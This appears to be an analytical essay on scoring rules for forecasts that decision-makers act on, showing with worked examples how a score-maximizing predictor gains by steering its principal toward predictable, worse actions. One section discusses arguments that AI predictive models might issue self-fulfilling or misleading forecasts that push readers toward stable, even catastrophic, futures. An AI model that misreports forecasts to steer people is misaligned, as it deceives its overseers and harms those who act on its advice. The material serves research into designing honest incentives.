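Suppose Route A would jam on 40 percent of days if the drivers took it, and Route B on 90 percent. An honest forecast sends them to Route A and earns an expected Brier score of −0.48. If the forecaster instead falsely gives Route A a 95 percent chance of a jam, and honestly gives Route B 90 percent, the drivers take Route B and the expected score is −0.18. They then sit in traffic on nine days out of ten. A camera showing Route A empty would not expose the lie, because the forecaster predicted a jam there only if the drivers took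 that route.

### What the argument assumes

As in the firm's case, the principal must act on the reports and see only the result of the action it chooses. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on paying for advice, points out that the evidence used to score the advice then depends on the advice. The principal must also lack good information of its own. If it already knew that action 1 succeeds half the time, a report of 20 percent would only make it distrust the predictor.

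The impossibility results also assume that the score must work whatever the predictor believes. If the principal knows that every available action has at least a 50 percent chance of success, an ordinary Brier score is enough under the max rule, because G rises with the chance of success over that range.

The predictor's incentive depends on how predictable an action's outcome seems to it, which may have little to do with how random the outcome is. Suppose a new treatment works for either 90 percent or 10 percent of patients, and the predictor thinks the two possibilities equally likely. Its honest forecast for the next patient is 50 percent, which has the lowest expected score of any honest forecast. The predictor would rather steer the principal to an old treatment known to work for 25 percent of patients. Steering therefore discourages risky actions, unfamiliar actions, and the experiments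 that would make the unfamiliar ones familiar.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, the predictor has no stake in the outcome, but a stake could help the principal. If the predictor received a bonus whenever the action succeeded, lying would add 0.125 to its expected Brier score but cut its chance of the bonus by 25 percentage points, so a bonus of more than 0.5 points would make honesty the better choice. Other stakes make the problem worse. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Boutilier studies experts who want the principal to make a particular decision and may distort their forecasts to get it. He proposes compensating the expert for whatever it loses when the principal decides otherwise.

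Predictability can't be corrected in the same way, by giving the predictor extra points when the principal takes a hard-to-predict action. Subtracting G from the score would make an honest forecast earn zero on average for every action. But the principal doesn't know the true probability, so it would have to calculate G from the report, and the predictor could then gain by misreporting. Under the Brier rule, a predictor who believes action 2 has a 25 percent chance of success would report 37.5 percent. It would lose 0.031 points for inaccuracy but gain 0.094 from the larger allowance for uncertainty, for an expected total of 0.0625 instead of zero.

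Boeken and colleagues avoid this by calculating the allowance from results instead of reports, which requires the principal to take the chosen action at least twice. For a yes-or-no outcome, the principal takes the squared difference between the forecast and the observed share of successes, p̂, and then subtracts p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), where n is the number of attempts. The subtracted term estimates how much of the squared difference comes from chance. An honest forecast then has an expected penalty of zero for either action, so the predictor gains nothing by steering. But reporting 20 and 25 percent also has an expected penalty of zero, so the predictor has no incentive to tell the truth about action 1.

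### Equally predictable actions

Under the ordinary scores, a predictor is similarly indifferent between two equally predictable actions. This does no harm if both have the same chance of success, because the principal does equally well with either. Chen and Kash corrected Othman and Sandholm's definition of quasi-strict properness, which did not allow for such ties. If both actions succeed half the time, a predictor who reports 40 and 50 percent expects the same score as an honest one, even under Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule.

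Ties are more serious when one action's chance of success equals the other's chance of failure. Suppose action 1 succeeds 70 percent of the time and action 2 succeeds 30 percent of the time. Under the Brier rule, an honest forecast of either has an expected score of −0.42, so the steering gain is zero. The predictor has no incentive either to lie or to be honest, although the principal's chance of success depends on which it does. A slight preference for action 2, for any reason, would make the predictor steer the principal toward it.

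If action 2 succeeds 29 percent of the time instead, the predictor gains about 0.008 points by steering the principal to it, roughly a fifteenth of the gain in Othman and Sandholm's example. The principal's chance of success falls by 41 percentage points, compared with 25 in their example.

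## Intensive care: when the false forecast can be checked

In Othman and Sandholm's example, the lie doesn't lower the predictor's score because it concerns an action that the principal never takes. A lie about the outcome the principal observes is penalized, but the predictor can still score higher than it would by telling the truth. Hudson's example of an intensive care unit allows both kinds of lie. The unit gives extra care to any patient whose forecast chance of dying is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90 percent with ordinary care and 20 percent with extra care.

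### One forecast per patient

Suppose the predictor reports a single probability of death for each patient. As in the epidemic example, no report can be accurate for this type of patient. A report above 70 percent triggers extra care, which cuts the chance of death to 20 percent. A report of 70 percent or less means ordinary care and a 90 percent chance of death. According to Hudson, if the predictor were trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the forecast towards the observed results, its forecast would swing back and forth across the threshold.

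A predictor that takes the threshold into account will report exactly 70 percent. That is the closest it can get to 90 percent if the patient gets ordinary care, and the closest it can get to 20 percent if the patient gets extra care is just above 70.

| Report | Care given | True chance of death | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | ordinary | 90% | −0.441 | −0.260 | 0.867 |
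| just above 70% | extra | 20% | −1.035 | −0.820 | 0.499 |

An accurate forecast for an untreated patient would have an expected log score of −0.325, so the false forecast loses 0.116 in divergence. The predictor accepts this loss because triggering extra care would lower its expected score far more. Even if the unit's rule allowed an accurate forecast of 20 percent for a treated patient, who would probably live, the expected score would be −0.500, which is worse than the score for the false forecast about an untreated patient who will probably die.

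Whether these patients get extra care depends on where the hospital sets the threshold. If a predictor has to report about 70 percent, a death gives it a better score than a survival, so the predictor benefits when death is more likely. If the threshold were 40 percent, a survival would give the better score. The predictor would then report just above 40 percent, for an expected log score of −0.592 instead of −0.876, and the patient would get extra care. That forecast would still be false, because the true chance of death with extra care is 20 percent. The predictor's incentive switches at a threshold of 50 percent under all three scoring rules, and no forecast is accurate for any threshold from 20 percent up to, but not including, 90. Lowering the threshold would save more of these patients, but it would also send extra care to others who may need it less.

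### Forecasts that shift their own outcome gradually

Other forecasts influence the outcome more smoothly. A forecast of high inflation can lead people to buy goods early, which pushes prices up. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this kind of influence as a drift towards the forecast. If b is the probability of yes before anyone hears the forecast, a report of p changes it to

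f(p) = αp + (1 − α)b,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the forecast pulls the outcome. Unlike the hospital's forecast, this one can be accurate, because a report of b leaves the probability at b.

The predictor can still gain by exaggerating. Suppose b is 87.5 percent and α is 0.2. An honest report has an expected Brier score of −0.219. If the predictor reports 100 percent instead, the true probability rises to 90 percent and the expected score rises to −0.200. The forecast is then 10 percentage points too high, and the principal can check it against the results.

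The size of the error follows from the tangent formula for the expected score, with f(p) as the belief:

S(p, f(p)) = G(p) + G'(p)(f(p) − p).

If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of this expression must be zero there, which gives

p − f(p) = f'(p) × G'(p)/G''(p).

The error is the strength of the forecast's influence, f'(p), multiplied by a ratio that depends only on the scoring rule. For the Brier rule the ratio is p − ½, so the error is at most half the strength of the influence. With α = 0.2, this maximum is 10 points, as in the example. For the log rule the ratio never exceeds 0.224, so the error is at most about 4.5 points.

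Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this bound for any number of outcomes and use it to look for scoring rules that keep the error small. They find such rules for yes-or-no forecasts. If G'(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere, so a large enough K makes the error as small as the principal likes. But such a rule spreads its penalties very unevenly. To keep the error below one percentage point when α is 0.2, K must be 20, and the same misreport is then penalized 28 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. They also prove that every rule with a small enough error has a similar imbalance. This rule also gives an honest predictor a higher score the more likely yes is, so the predictor would still gain by making yes happen.

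With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is weak, the error is at least proportional to the strength of that influence.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes under a rule equivalent to Brier. They drew 1,000 random linear functions from the forecast to the outcome probabilities and searched for the best-scoring report under each. The search finished for 948 of them. The best report differed from the resulting probabilities by an average distance of 0.100, and the middle half of these errors lay between 0.042 and 0.138. An error of 0.1 is roughly equivalent to overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. The best report was on average 0.152 away from the accurate forecast. Such errors would matter in most decisions, but few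 real forecasts are likely to influence outcomes as strongly as the simulated ones did. According to a line the researchers fitted to their results, a change in the simulated forecast could on average move the outcome probabilities up to about 56 percent as far.

In Chan's second model, influence works in the opposite direction, and an extreme forecast pulls the outcome towards 50 percent, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote. The predictor then understates its confidence to keep the outcome predictable. In Chan's numerical comparison of the three common rules, the Brier and spherical rules kept the best report closer to the truth in the second model, but no rule was best throughout in the first. A principal who doesn't know how people will react to a forecast therefore can't tell which rule is safest.

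Chan also considers a fine for misreporting, whose expected size grows with the gap between p and b. However large the fine, honesty is never the best strategy under a strictly proper score in either model, unless b is 0, 50 or 100 percent. For small lies, the fine and the loss of accuracy both grow roughly with the square of the lie, while the benefit of moving the outcome grows in proportion to it. Making a small lie ten times smaller therefore cuts the fine and the loss of accuracy about a hundredfold but the benefit only tenfold, so a small enough lie leaves the forecaster better off than honesty.

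The fine does make the lie smaller. Suppose the expected fine is k(p − b)², and the score is the single-term Brier score, half the size of the one used in the tables. If the pull is not too strong, Chan's formula for the best report becomes

p = b + α(2b − 1)/(2 − 4α + 2k),

with the result cut off at 0 and 1. If b is 70 percent and α is 0.2, the predictor reports 76.7 percent without a fine, 72.5 percent when k is 1 and 70.4 percent when k is 10.

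Chan proposes dropping the score and paying the predictor a fixed fee minus the fine, which leaves it no reason to move the outcome. This requires someone to find out what b was. An investigator might learn that from a financial institution's internal documents, but Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a cost on an algorithm.

### A forecast with and without extra care

If the hospital asks for a forecast for each kind of care, the accurate answer is 90 percent with ordinary care and 20 percent with extra care. If the predictor gives this answer, the patient gets extra care. Hudson points out that the best-scoring pair of forecasts is 90 percent with ordinary care and more than 90 percent with extra care, which makes extra care look harmful.

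| Rule | Honest forecasts, extra care | False forecast, ordinary care | Steering gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.500 | −0.325 | 0.175 |
| Brier | −0.320 | −0.180 | 0.140 |
| Spherical | 0.825 | 0.906 | 0.081 |

For every 100 such patients, the lie causes 70 more deaths on average. As in Othman and Sandholm's example, the lie doesn't lower the predictor's score. Asking for two forecasts instead of one raises the predictor's expected log score from −0.441 to −0.325 but does not change the patients' outcomes.

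Steering improves the predictor's score because the two chances of survival, 10 and 80 percent, add up to less than 100 percent. If extra care cut mortality below 10 percent, a false forecast would not improve the score. A moderately effective treatment for a very dangerous illness is therefore more vulnerable to steering than an excellent one.

### When the principal already knows one option

The predictor can't mislead the principal without lowering its score if the principal already knows, perhaps from long experience, that the better option succeeds with probability v. To steer the principal to a worse option, whose true chance of success is q, the predictor has to claim that this option succeeds with probability greater than v. The principal then takes that option and sees the result, so the false forecast is scored.

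The cheapest such lie is a report barely above v, because any higher figure is further from the truth. Its expected score is, as nearly as makes no difference, S(v,q). An honest predictor would see the principal take the known option and would expect G(v). The tangent formula gives the difference:

steering gain = S(v,q) − G(v) = G'(v)(q − v).

Since q is below v, the gain is positive only if G slopes downward at v. For a symmetric, strictly proper rule, that happens only when v is below 50 percent.

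Suppose the known option succeeds 30 percent of the time and the alternative 2 percent. The first column below shows how much the predictor's score would gain if it could get the principal to take the alternative without lying about it. The second shows how much the score would lose if it reported 30 percent for the alternative when the truth is 2 percent.

| Rule | Gain from predictability | Divergence paid | Steering gain |
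|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.513 | 0.276 | 0.237 |
| Brier | 0.381 | 0.157 | 0.224 |
| Spherical | 0.219 | 0.072 | 0.147 |

Under every scoring rule, the divergence offsets less than 55 percent of the steering gain. As a share of the gap in expected score between a coin flip and certainty, the gain is 50 percent under the spherical rule, 45 percent under Brier and 34 percent under log.

The lie raises the predictor's score because a forecast of 30 percent scores higher when the action fails than when it succeeds. Under the log rule, the score is −0.357 for a failure and −1.204 for a success. Once the predictor has to report 30 percent for whichever option the principal takes, its expected score is highest if the principal takes the option most likely to fail. If the principal has several untested options, all worse than the known one, the predictor will recommend the worst.

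This lie is easier to catch than one that doesn't lower the predictor's score. If the principal used the alternative 100 times, the forecasts would imply about 30 successes, but there would be about two. An auditor who compared forecasts with frequencies would soon notice. One who compared only average scores would not, because the lying predictor's expected Brier score is −0.196, which is higher than an honest predictor's −0.42. A principal who makes the choice only once has no frequencies to compare with the forecast.

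One option known to have at least a 50 percent chance of success fully protects the principal under a symmetric proper rule and the max rule, however bad or uncertain the other options are. The principal will choose another option only if the predictor reports a chance above 50 percent for it, and with such a report a success scores better than a failure. So for any report that gets an option chosen, the predictor expects the highest score if that option is the best one on the menu, and its best report for that option is the true chance of success. If the known option succeeds 60 percent of the time, getting the 2 percent alternative chosen by overstating its chance would lower the predictor's expected log score by 0.235.

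A known option that succeeds less than half the time gives no such protection, and the predictor may even steer the principal towards it by lying about a better, untested option, without lowering its own score. The hospital's protection therefore depends on which kind of care it already understands. Knowing from its records that 90 percent of these patients die with ordinary care doesn't protect it, because the lie is about extra care. But if a good trial had established that 20 percent die with extra care, the predictor could steer the hospital to ordinary care only by claiming that even fewer die with it. The predictor's expected log score would then fall from −0.500 to −1.471, because 90 percent of the patients would die.

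### Decision rules that reward a false forecast

A principal who takes an untested option only if the report exceeds 30 percent unintentionally makes the true forecast useless to the predictor, because the principal never takes the predictable option if the predictor reports the true 2 percent. Boeken and colleagues prove that a decision rule of this kind, if it meets a mild condition, can defeat any scoring rule that uses only the forecast for the action taken.

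The condition involves two actions, one hard to predict and one easy. Let P₀ and P₁ be their true outcome distributions, and let F be a false forecast for the easy one. The condition is that these can be chosen so that

G(P₀) < S(F, P₁) < G(P₁).

The condition is that a false forecast about the easy action scores worse than a true forecast about the same action, but better than a true forecast about the hard action. The log, Brier and spherical rules all meet this condition. In the example with the known option, P₀ is 30 percent, P₁ is 2 percent and F is 30 percent.

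The proof constructs a principal who takes the easy action only if the report for it is exactly F, and takes the hard action otherwise. An honest report leads to the hard action and an expected score of G(P₀), while reporting F leads to the easy action and a higher expected score. No accurate forecast achieves the highest score, so a predictor that maximizes its expected score gives a false forecast even for the action taken. The predictor's report doesn't change the outcome of either action, so the problem comes entirely from how the forecasts determine the principal's choice.

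Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with Othman and Sandholm's two actions, which succeed 50 and 25 percent of the time. The principal takes the 25 percent action only if the predictor reports at most 40 percent for the first action and at least 40 percent for the second. The predictor reports 40 percent for both. Both forecasts are wrong, but its expected Brier score is −0.42, which is better than the −0.5 it would get by reporting honestly. Under the max rule, the best lie in the same example included a true forecast for the action taken.

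Choosing at random some of the time does not remove the problem. In a variant of the example, the principal picks between the two actions by coin toss a third of the time and follows the same rule otherwise. Reporting 40 percent for both still has a higher expected score than reporting honestly, −0.437 against −0.479, even though every forecast now has some chance of being checked. The theorem covers this case too, and its proof uses a principal who takes the easy action by chance so rarely that the predictor loses little accuracy by reporting F.

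The decision rule in the proof is artificial, since no sensible principal would insist on one exact figure. The rules involving the known option and the hospital's threshold are more ordinary and have a similar effect. The theorem also does not rule out a score designed for one decision rule, such as Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric score for the max rule. But a principal who uses an ordinary score without considering how it will use the forecasts has no guarantee that even the forecasts it can check are honest.

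## Larger menus: when the gain grows and when it shrinks

The examples so far had two actions, but a firm may have dozens of possible campaigns. A longer menu gives the predictor more chances to find a predictable action to steer towards. The principal's best action also tends to be better on a longer menu, and an action that almost always succeeds is predictable. The steering gain is the highest G on the menu minus the G of the best action. It therefore shrinks when the best action is also close to certain, and grows when the near-certain actions are bad.

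### Menus filled at random

Suppose the menu has K actions whose chances of success are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Under the Brier rule, G(q) = −2q(1 − q).

If the predictor is honest, the principal takes the action with the highest chance of success, M. That chance is below some value m only if all K chances are, which has probability m^K. It follows that M averages K/(K + 1) and M² averages K/(K + 2), so the honest predictor's average score is

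−2[K/(K + 1) − K/(K + 2)] = −2K/((K + 1)(K + 2)).

A steering predictor instead wants the action whose chance of success is furthest from 50 percent. Let u = |2q − 1|, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for certainty, so that G(q) = −(1 − u²)/2. Since u is also uniform between 0 and 1, the square of the largest u on the menu averages K/(K + 2), and the steering predictor's average score is

−½[1 − K/(K + 2)] = −1/(K + 2).

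Subtracting the honest score from this gives

average steering gain = (K − 1)/((K + 1)(K + 2)).

The table also gives the average gain under the log rule, from the same kind of calculation.

| Actions on the menu | Success rate, honest predictor | Success rate, steering predictor | Brier gain | Log gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 0.083 | 0.102 |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 80% | 50% | 0.100 | 0.128 |
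| 10 | 91% | 50% | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 0.0096 | 0.022 |

The gain peaks at three or four actions and then falls, because on a long menu the best action almost always succeeds and an honest forecast of it already scores well. The gain falls more slowly under the log rule, which gives more weight to small differences between actions whose outcomes are nearly certain.

The principal's loss keeps growing with the length of the menu, even as the predictor's gain shrinks. Whatever the menu's length, the most predictable action is a likely success half the time, in which case it is also the best action and the predictor has no reason to lie. Otherwise it is a likely failure and the worst action on the menu. With ten actions, the principal in this second case gets an action that succeeds 4.5 percent of the time on average, when the best would have succeeded 86 percent of the time.

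A predictor that cares only about its score will steer for a hundredth of a point as readily as for a tenth, but a small bonus for success can outweigh a small gain. Let y be the best action's chance of failing and x the worst action's chance of success. Steering from the best to the worst raises the expected Brier score by 2(y − x)(1 − x − y) and lowers the chance of success by 1 − x − y, so a bonus of more than 2(y − x) points for each success makes honesty the better choice. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the threshold is half a point, as before. On a random menu of 100 actions, the best action has more than a 5 percent chance of failing only about once in 170 menus, so a bonus of 0.1 points removes the incentive to steer in over 99 percent of cases. With two random actions, the same bonus only reduces steering from 50 percent of cases to 45 percent.

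Hudson found a similar link between good actions and predictable ones in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly initialized neural network set the outcome probabilities, and a simulated principal with random preferences usually took the action with the best forecast. Models trained without an incentive to steer scored slightly better on the actions the principal took than across all eight, because the actions the principal valued more tended to have more extreme outcome distributions. An expected value is an average, so it can be very high only if most of the probability falls on outcomes the principal likes. Very bad actions also tend to be predictable for the same reason.

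That tendency did not protect the simulated principal. When Hudson's training rewarded steering, the models' accuracy on the chosen action rose the most, but their accuracy across all actions improved early and then dropped sharply. The principal's results stopped improving sooner, and at a lower level, than with the other models.

### An option that is sure to fail

Random menus rarely contain an action that is certain to fail, but real ones often do. Suppose the best action succeeds half the time and another is sure to fail. An honest forecast of the best action gets the lowest G, and a forecast of the sure failure gets the highest. The steering gain is the full range of G, which is 0.693 under the log rule, 0.5 under Brier and 0.293 under spherical, minus the small correction for an action that is certain to fail.

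Adding a thousand more actions that succeed between 0 and 50 percent of the time doesn't change the gain, since none of them is the best or the most predictable. The gain falls only if a new action is better than the current best one. If the best action succeeds 90 percent of the time, steering gains the predictor at most 0.325 under the log rule and 0.18 under the Brier rule.

One sure failure also undoes much of the benefit of a long random menu. Adding it to ten random actions raises the average Brier gain from 0.068 to 0.152, and adding it to a hundred raises the gain from 0.0096 to 0.019. The principal's success rate falls from 50 percent to zero, because the predictor now prefers the sure failure on every menu.

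Many organizations face such a menu whenever they make a decision, because they can nearly always cancel, decline or wait. A cancelled product sells no units, and a postponed bridge will not open by June. The principal usually knows this, so the predictor can't pretend that cancelling will meet the target. But if it reports that every other option is hopeless too, a principal who would rather not waste money will cancel.

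The outcome of doing nothing is predictable only where things are stable. A patient with a mild chronic condition will probably feel much the same next month without treatment, but a firm that does nothing during a price war may have no idea what its sales will be. Irreversible steps can have very predictable outcomes because they remove later decisions, which are a source of uncertainty. A council that fells a wood can be sure that no owls will nest there next spring, but if it only thins the wood, it can't be sure how many will. The outcomes of some other irreversible steps, such as releasing a foreign species of fish into a lake, are hard to predict.

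Cancelling a product makes its sales certain, but not the firm's total profit, which also depends on what the staff do instead. If the principal scores forecasts of total profit rather than sales, the forecaster has less reason to steer the principal towards cancellation, though the forecasts will probably be less accurate for every option.

### Whether the most predictable futures are bad ones

In the worst case, a predictor would steer people towards a catastrophe because catastrophes are easy to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about AI models whose predictions about the world people read and act on. Such a model might choose a forecast for its effect on the outcome. If it maximizes accuracy, even on one prediction at a time, it does best with a self-fulfilling forecast that leads to a state of the world almost nothing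 could prevent. It could therefore predict highly stable worlds, which are not generally good, since "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones."

Hubinger and colleagues argue that even if people refused to act on forecasts of disaster, the model would have an incentive to look for predictable futures that merely seem good to readers, and that people are poor judges of the distant future. For instance, a forecast of no burglaries fits both a safe town and an abandoned one. People may also bring about a future that they can see is bad. If a model forecasts that a share price will fall, the shareholders would all prefer a rise, but each does better by selling, which makes the price fall.

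When the principal chooses from a menu of actions, it has somewhat more protection because it sees a forecast for every action. The predictor can get a plainly disastrous action chosen only by making all the alternatives look at least as bad. It can more easily pass off a harmful action as a good one when the forecast doesn't cover the harmful outcomes.

It is also uncertain whether any model would behave this way. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible, but do not assume, that models will generally try to maximize accuracy. They add that a model maximizing some other, unknown measure could be even more dangerous. A language model learns from historical text, which its own predictions never influenced, so its training neither rewards nor penalizes accounting for how its predictions affect outcomes. Hudson lists several ways the behavior could arise anyway. A model might search through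 possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, or developers and customers might keep the models with the best records, some of which achieved those records by steering outcomes.

The argument also depends on what the predictor forecasts. A model scored on one share price gains from a stable share price, which doesn't require a stable world. Predictability itself also doesn't favor bad outcomes. If doctors eradicate a disease, next year's number of cases is just as easy to predict as if everyone were certain to catch it. The claim that predictable futures are mostly bad is strongest for broad questions about what people will do, because much of the uncertainty comes from people's freedom to choose. Hubinger and colleagues assert this claim in a single sentence without trying to measure it. Oesterheld and colleagues make the milder point that an incentive to bring about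 low-entropy outcomes is undesirable even if the forecasts are roughly accurate.

One possible safeguard is to ask the model what would happen if nobody read its forecast. People could commit to ignoring the forecast whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, and ask the model about that case. Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about this, because other AI systems might anticipate the forecast and act on it. They think people would probably need to ask about a world with no powerful AI.

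### What the description of an action leaves open

A short menu of actions may contain many more options than it lists, because each action can be carried out in many ways. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant without specifying what he would order. By predicting that he won't enjoy the meal, the predictor can influence him to choose a cheap dish.

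Suppose that at one restaurant the professor would enjoy the fish 60 percent of the time and the cheap soup 10 percent of the time. He orders the fish if the forecast for the restaurant is at least 50 percent, and the soup otherwise. Forecasts of 60 percent and 10 percent are both accurate, since the first leads him to order the fish and the second the soup. The 10 percent forecast has the better expected Brier score (−0.18 versus −0.48), so the predictor reports 10 percent for this restaurant and less for the others, and the professor doesn't enjoy his lunch 90 percent of the time.

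The forecast for the restaurant he goes to is true, and more lunches there would only confirm it. But the forecast also affects his enjoyment through his choice of dish, so it is no longer what Boeken and colleagues call forecast-invariant.

Listing the fish and the soup as separate actions gives each forecast a single correct value. The predictor can still steer the professor to the soup, but only by giving a false forecast for the fish, and he can discover this by occasionally trying the fish.

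Describing actions in more detail makes the menu longer. Five restaurants with 20 dishes each make 100 actions, and each further yes-or-no detail, such as whether to sit outside, doubles the number. Hudson points out that dividing the actions in any way reduces a forecast's influence on the outcome, and shows that a principal can search a long menu quickly by comparing one half with the other, then doing the same with the better half. A menu of 1,024 actions takes ten comparisons. The professor could ask first which cuisine he would most enjoy, then which restaurant and then which dish. Hudson's proof relies on scoring predictors against each other. With a single predictor and an ordinary score, every question would give the predictor another opportunity to steer.

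### A predictor that dislikes risk

The predictor has so far been indifferent to risk. Caution can either strengthen or weaken its incentive to favor predictable actions.

Caution first changes what the predictor reports. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an analyst whose pay follows a version of the Brier score, scaled to a maximum of 100. The analyst believes a project has a 75 percent chance of success. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average, while a report of 50 percent pays 75 either way. If the analyst is risk averse enough, they will prefer the sure 75.

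Liu and Saona assume constant risk aversion, which means that adding the same sum to every possible payment does not change which gamble a person prefers. A gamble is then worth as much to the predictor as a certain score of

−(1/a) ln(Σqᵢe^(−aS(p,i))),

where a measures how risk averse it is. As a approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary expected score. The value of a depends on the size of the stakes, so paying ten times as much for each point multiplies a by ten.

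Under the log rule, S(p,i) = ln pᵢ, so the predictor wants to make Σqᵢpᵢ^(−a) as small as possible. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that its best report for each outcome is proportional to qᵢ^(1/(1+a)), which lies closer to a uniform forecast than the truth does. Putting that report back into the formula gives the action a value of

−((1 + a)/a) ln(Σqᵢ^(1/(1+a))).

Without the minus sign, this is the Rényi entropy of order 1/(1 + a). Rényi entropies are a family of uncertainty measures that includes Shannon entropy, which has order 1. A risk-averse predictor with a log score therefore steers towards the action with the lowest Rényi entropy of order 1/(1 + a).

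When a = 1, the order is one half and the entropy is 2 ln(Σ√qᵢ). In Othman and Sandholm's example, this is 0.693 for the action that succeeds half the time and 0.624 for the one that succeeds a quarter of the time. The steering gain is 0.069, compared with 0.131 for a risk-neutral predictor. The predictor also reports a 36.6 percent chance of success for the action it recommends, when the true chance is 25 percent, so an auditor with enough results could detect the misreport.

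The gain is smaller because a 50 percent forecast scores the same after a success or a failure and so carries no risk, while an honest 25 percent forecast scores −0.288 after a failure and −1.386 after a success. Making the predictor more cautious reduces the gain further, to 0.013 when a = 10.

Risk aversion does not reduce the gain from steering from a coin flip to an action that is sure to fail, because a certain outcome carries no risk. Every Rényi entropy is 0.693 for a coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome, so the gain is 0.693 however risk averse the predictor is. Risk aversion shrinks the part of this gain between 50 and 25 percent, so it increases the part between 25 percent and certain failure. For example, the gain from steering between success rates of 1 percent and 0.2 percent rises from 0.042 for a risk-neutral predictor to 0.096 when a = 1.

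With many outcomes, caution can make steering more attractive even when both actions are fairly uncertain. The log rule already favored the steady courier over the fast one, which has a long tail of late days. When a = 1, the difference in value grows from 0.445 to 1.097, because the predictor would get a very low score if the delivery came on any particular late day.

A principal who knows a can restore honest reports by adjusting the payments. Liu and Saona show that a rule with payment s is proper for such a predictor exactly when the transformed payments e^(−as) are the tangents of a positive concave function C, just as the tangents of the convex function G define an ordinary proper rule. An honest forecast of q is then worth −(1/a) ln C(q) to the predictor. This value is convex in q because the logarithm of a positive concave function is concave, so if C has no straight segments, some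 more extreme belief still always scores higher.

For example, when a = 1, the principal could add 1 to the Brier penalty and pay minus the logarithm of the total. The predictor would then be honest about the action taken, but it would still steer towards the 25 percent action, which it would value at −0.318, compared with −0.405 for the 50 percent action.

If the principal doesn't know how risk averse the predictor is, it has very little choice of scoring rule. For yes-or-no outcomes, Liu and Saona find that only one kind of rule is proper for every value of a and still responds to reports between 0 and 100 percent. It pays a fixed sum if the outcome forecast as more likely occurs, and a smaller fixed sum otherwise. The principal learns which outcome is more likely but not by how much. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the rule also gives the predictor a 75 percent chance of the larger sum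 if the principal takes the worse action and a 50 percent chance if it takes the better one. Anyone who wants more money prefers the 75 percent chance, whatever their attitude to risk.

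## Sales figures: variance and entropy are not the same

With a yes-or-no outcome, the action with the lower variance also has the lower entropy, so it doesn't matter whether the score rewards low variance or low entropy. But a firm usually wants to know how many units it will sell, not just whether it will reach a target. For a numerical outcome like this, one action can have the lower variance and another the lower entropy, so the action the predictor favors depends on the scoring rule.

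### Bell-shaped forecasts

Suppose each forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the firm chooses the campaign with the higher expected sales.

Under the log rule, the score is the logarithm of the forecast's density (the height of the curve) at the actual sales figure y. For a normal forecast this is −½ ln(2πσ²) − (y − μ)²/(2σ²). If the forecast is honest, (y − μ)² averages σ², so the last term averages −½ and the expected score is −½ ln(2πeσ²).

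The firm could instead score only the mean, using the negative squared error, −(y − μ)². The honest expected score is then −σ². *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) notes that this rule is proper but not strictly proper. A predictor who reports the right mean gets the same expected score even if the reported standard deviation is wrong.

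The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the most popular scoring rule for numerical outcomes in meteorology, according to Waghmare and Ziegel. For every number x, a forecast implies a probability that sales will be x or less. The CRPS adds up the squared errors of these probabilities, so it is the sum of the Brier scores for every possible threshold. The expected penalty for an honest forecast is half the average distance between two independent draws from it. For a normal distribution that average distance is 2σ/√π, so the honest expected score is −σ/√π.

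| Rule | Mean 120, standard deviation 20 | Mean 80, standard deviation 2 | Steering gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −4.415 | −2.112 | 2.303 |
| Squared error | −400 | −4 | 396 |
| CRPS | −11.3 | −1.1 | 10.2 |

The predictor gets the gain by giving a truthful forecast for the worse campaign and claiming that the better one will sell fewer than 80 units. As a result, the firm loses 40 sales on average.

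As before, gains under different rules are on different scales. If the firm counted sales in dozens, the squared-error gain would shrink by a factor of 144 and the CRPS gain by a factor of 12. The log gain would stay the same, because a change of units shifts every log score by the same amount.

None of the three expected scores depends on μ. Fishkov and colleagues checked this for a range of uncertainty measures by raising the predicted means while keeping the variances fixed, and none of the measures changed. They consider this desirable, and for measuring uncertainty it is. But it also means that such a score gives a predictor no reason to prefer the firm selling 120 units over 80.

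The rules differ in how much they reward each reduction in spread. Halving the standard deviation always adds 0.693 to the log score. Under squared error, halving it from 20 to 10 adds 300 points, while halving it from 2 to 1 adds only 3. The log score for a density also has no upper limit, so a cancelled campaign, which is certain to sell nothing, would score infinitely well. The firm can prevent this by scoring the probability of the exact number of units sold, which caps the score at zero and hardly changes the figures in the table.

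Large sales figures also tend to be more variable. If many customers decide independently whether to buy, and each is unlikely to, the variance of sales is roughly equal to the mean. Under squared error, the expected score of an honest forecast is then roughly minus the expected sales, so each extra unit a campaign is expected to sell lowers that score by about one point. Scoring percentage errors instead can reverse which outcome scores better. Sales of 100 with a standard deviation of 10 are more predictable in units than sales of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 90, but less predictable in percentage terms (10% against 9%).

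### A gamble and a narrow range

Suppose campaign A is a bid for a single order of 100 units, with an even chance of success. Campaign B is a mailing that is equally likely to sell any whole number of units from 46 to 55. Average sales are 50 for A and 50.5 for B. The ranked probability score in the table is the version of the CRPS for discrete, ordered outcomes.

| Rule | A: 0 or 100 | B: 46 to 55 | Favored campaign |
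|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.693 | −2.303 | A |
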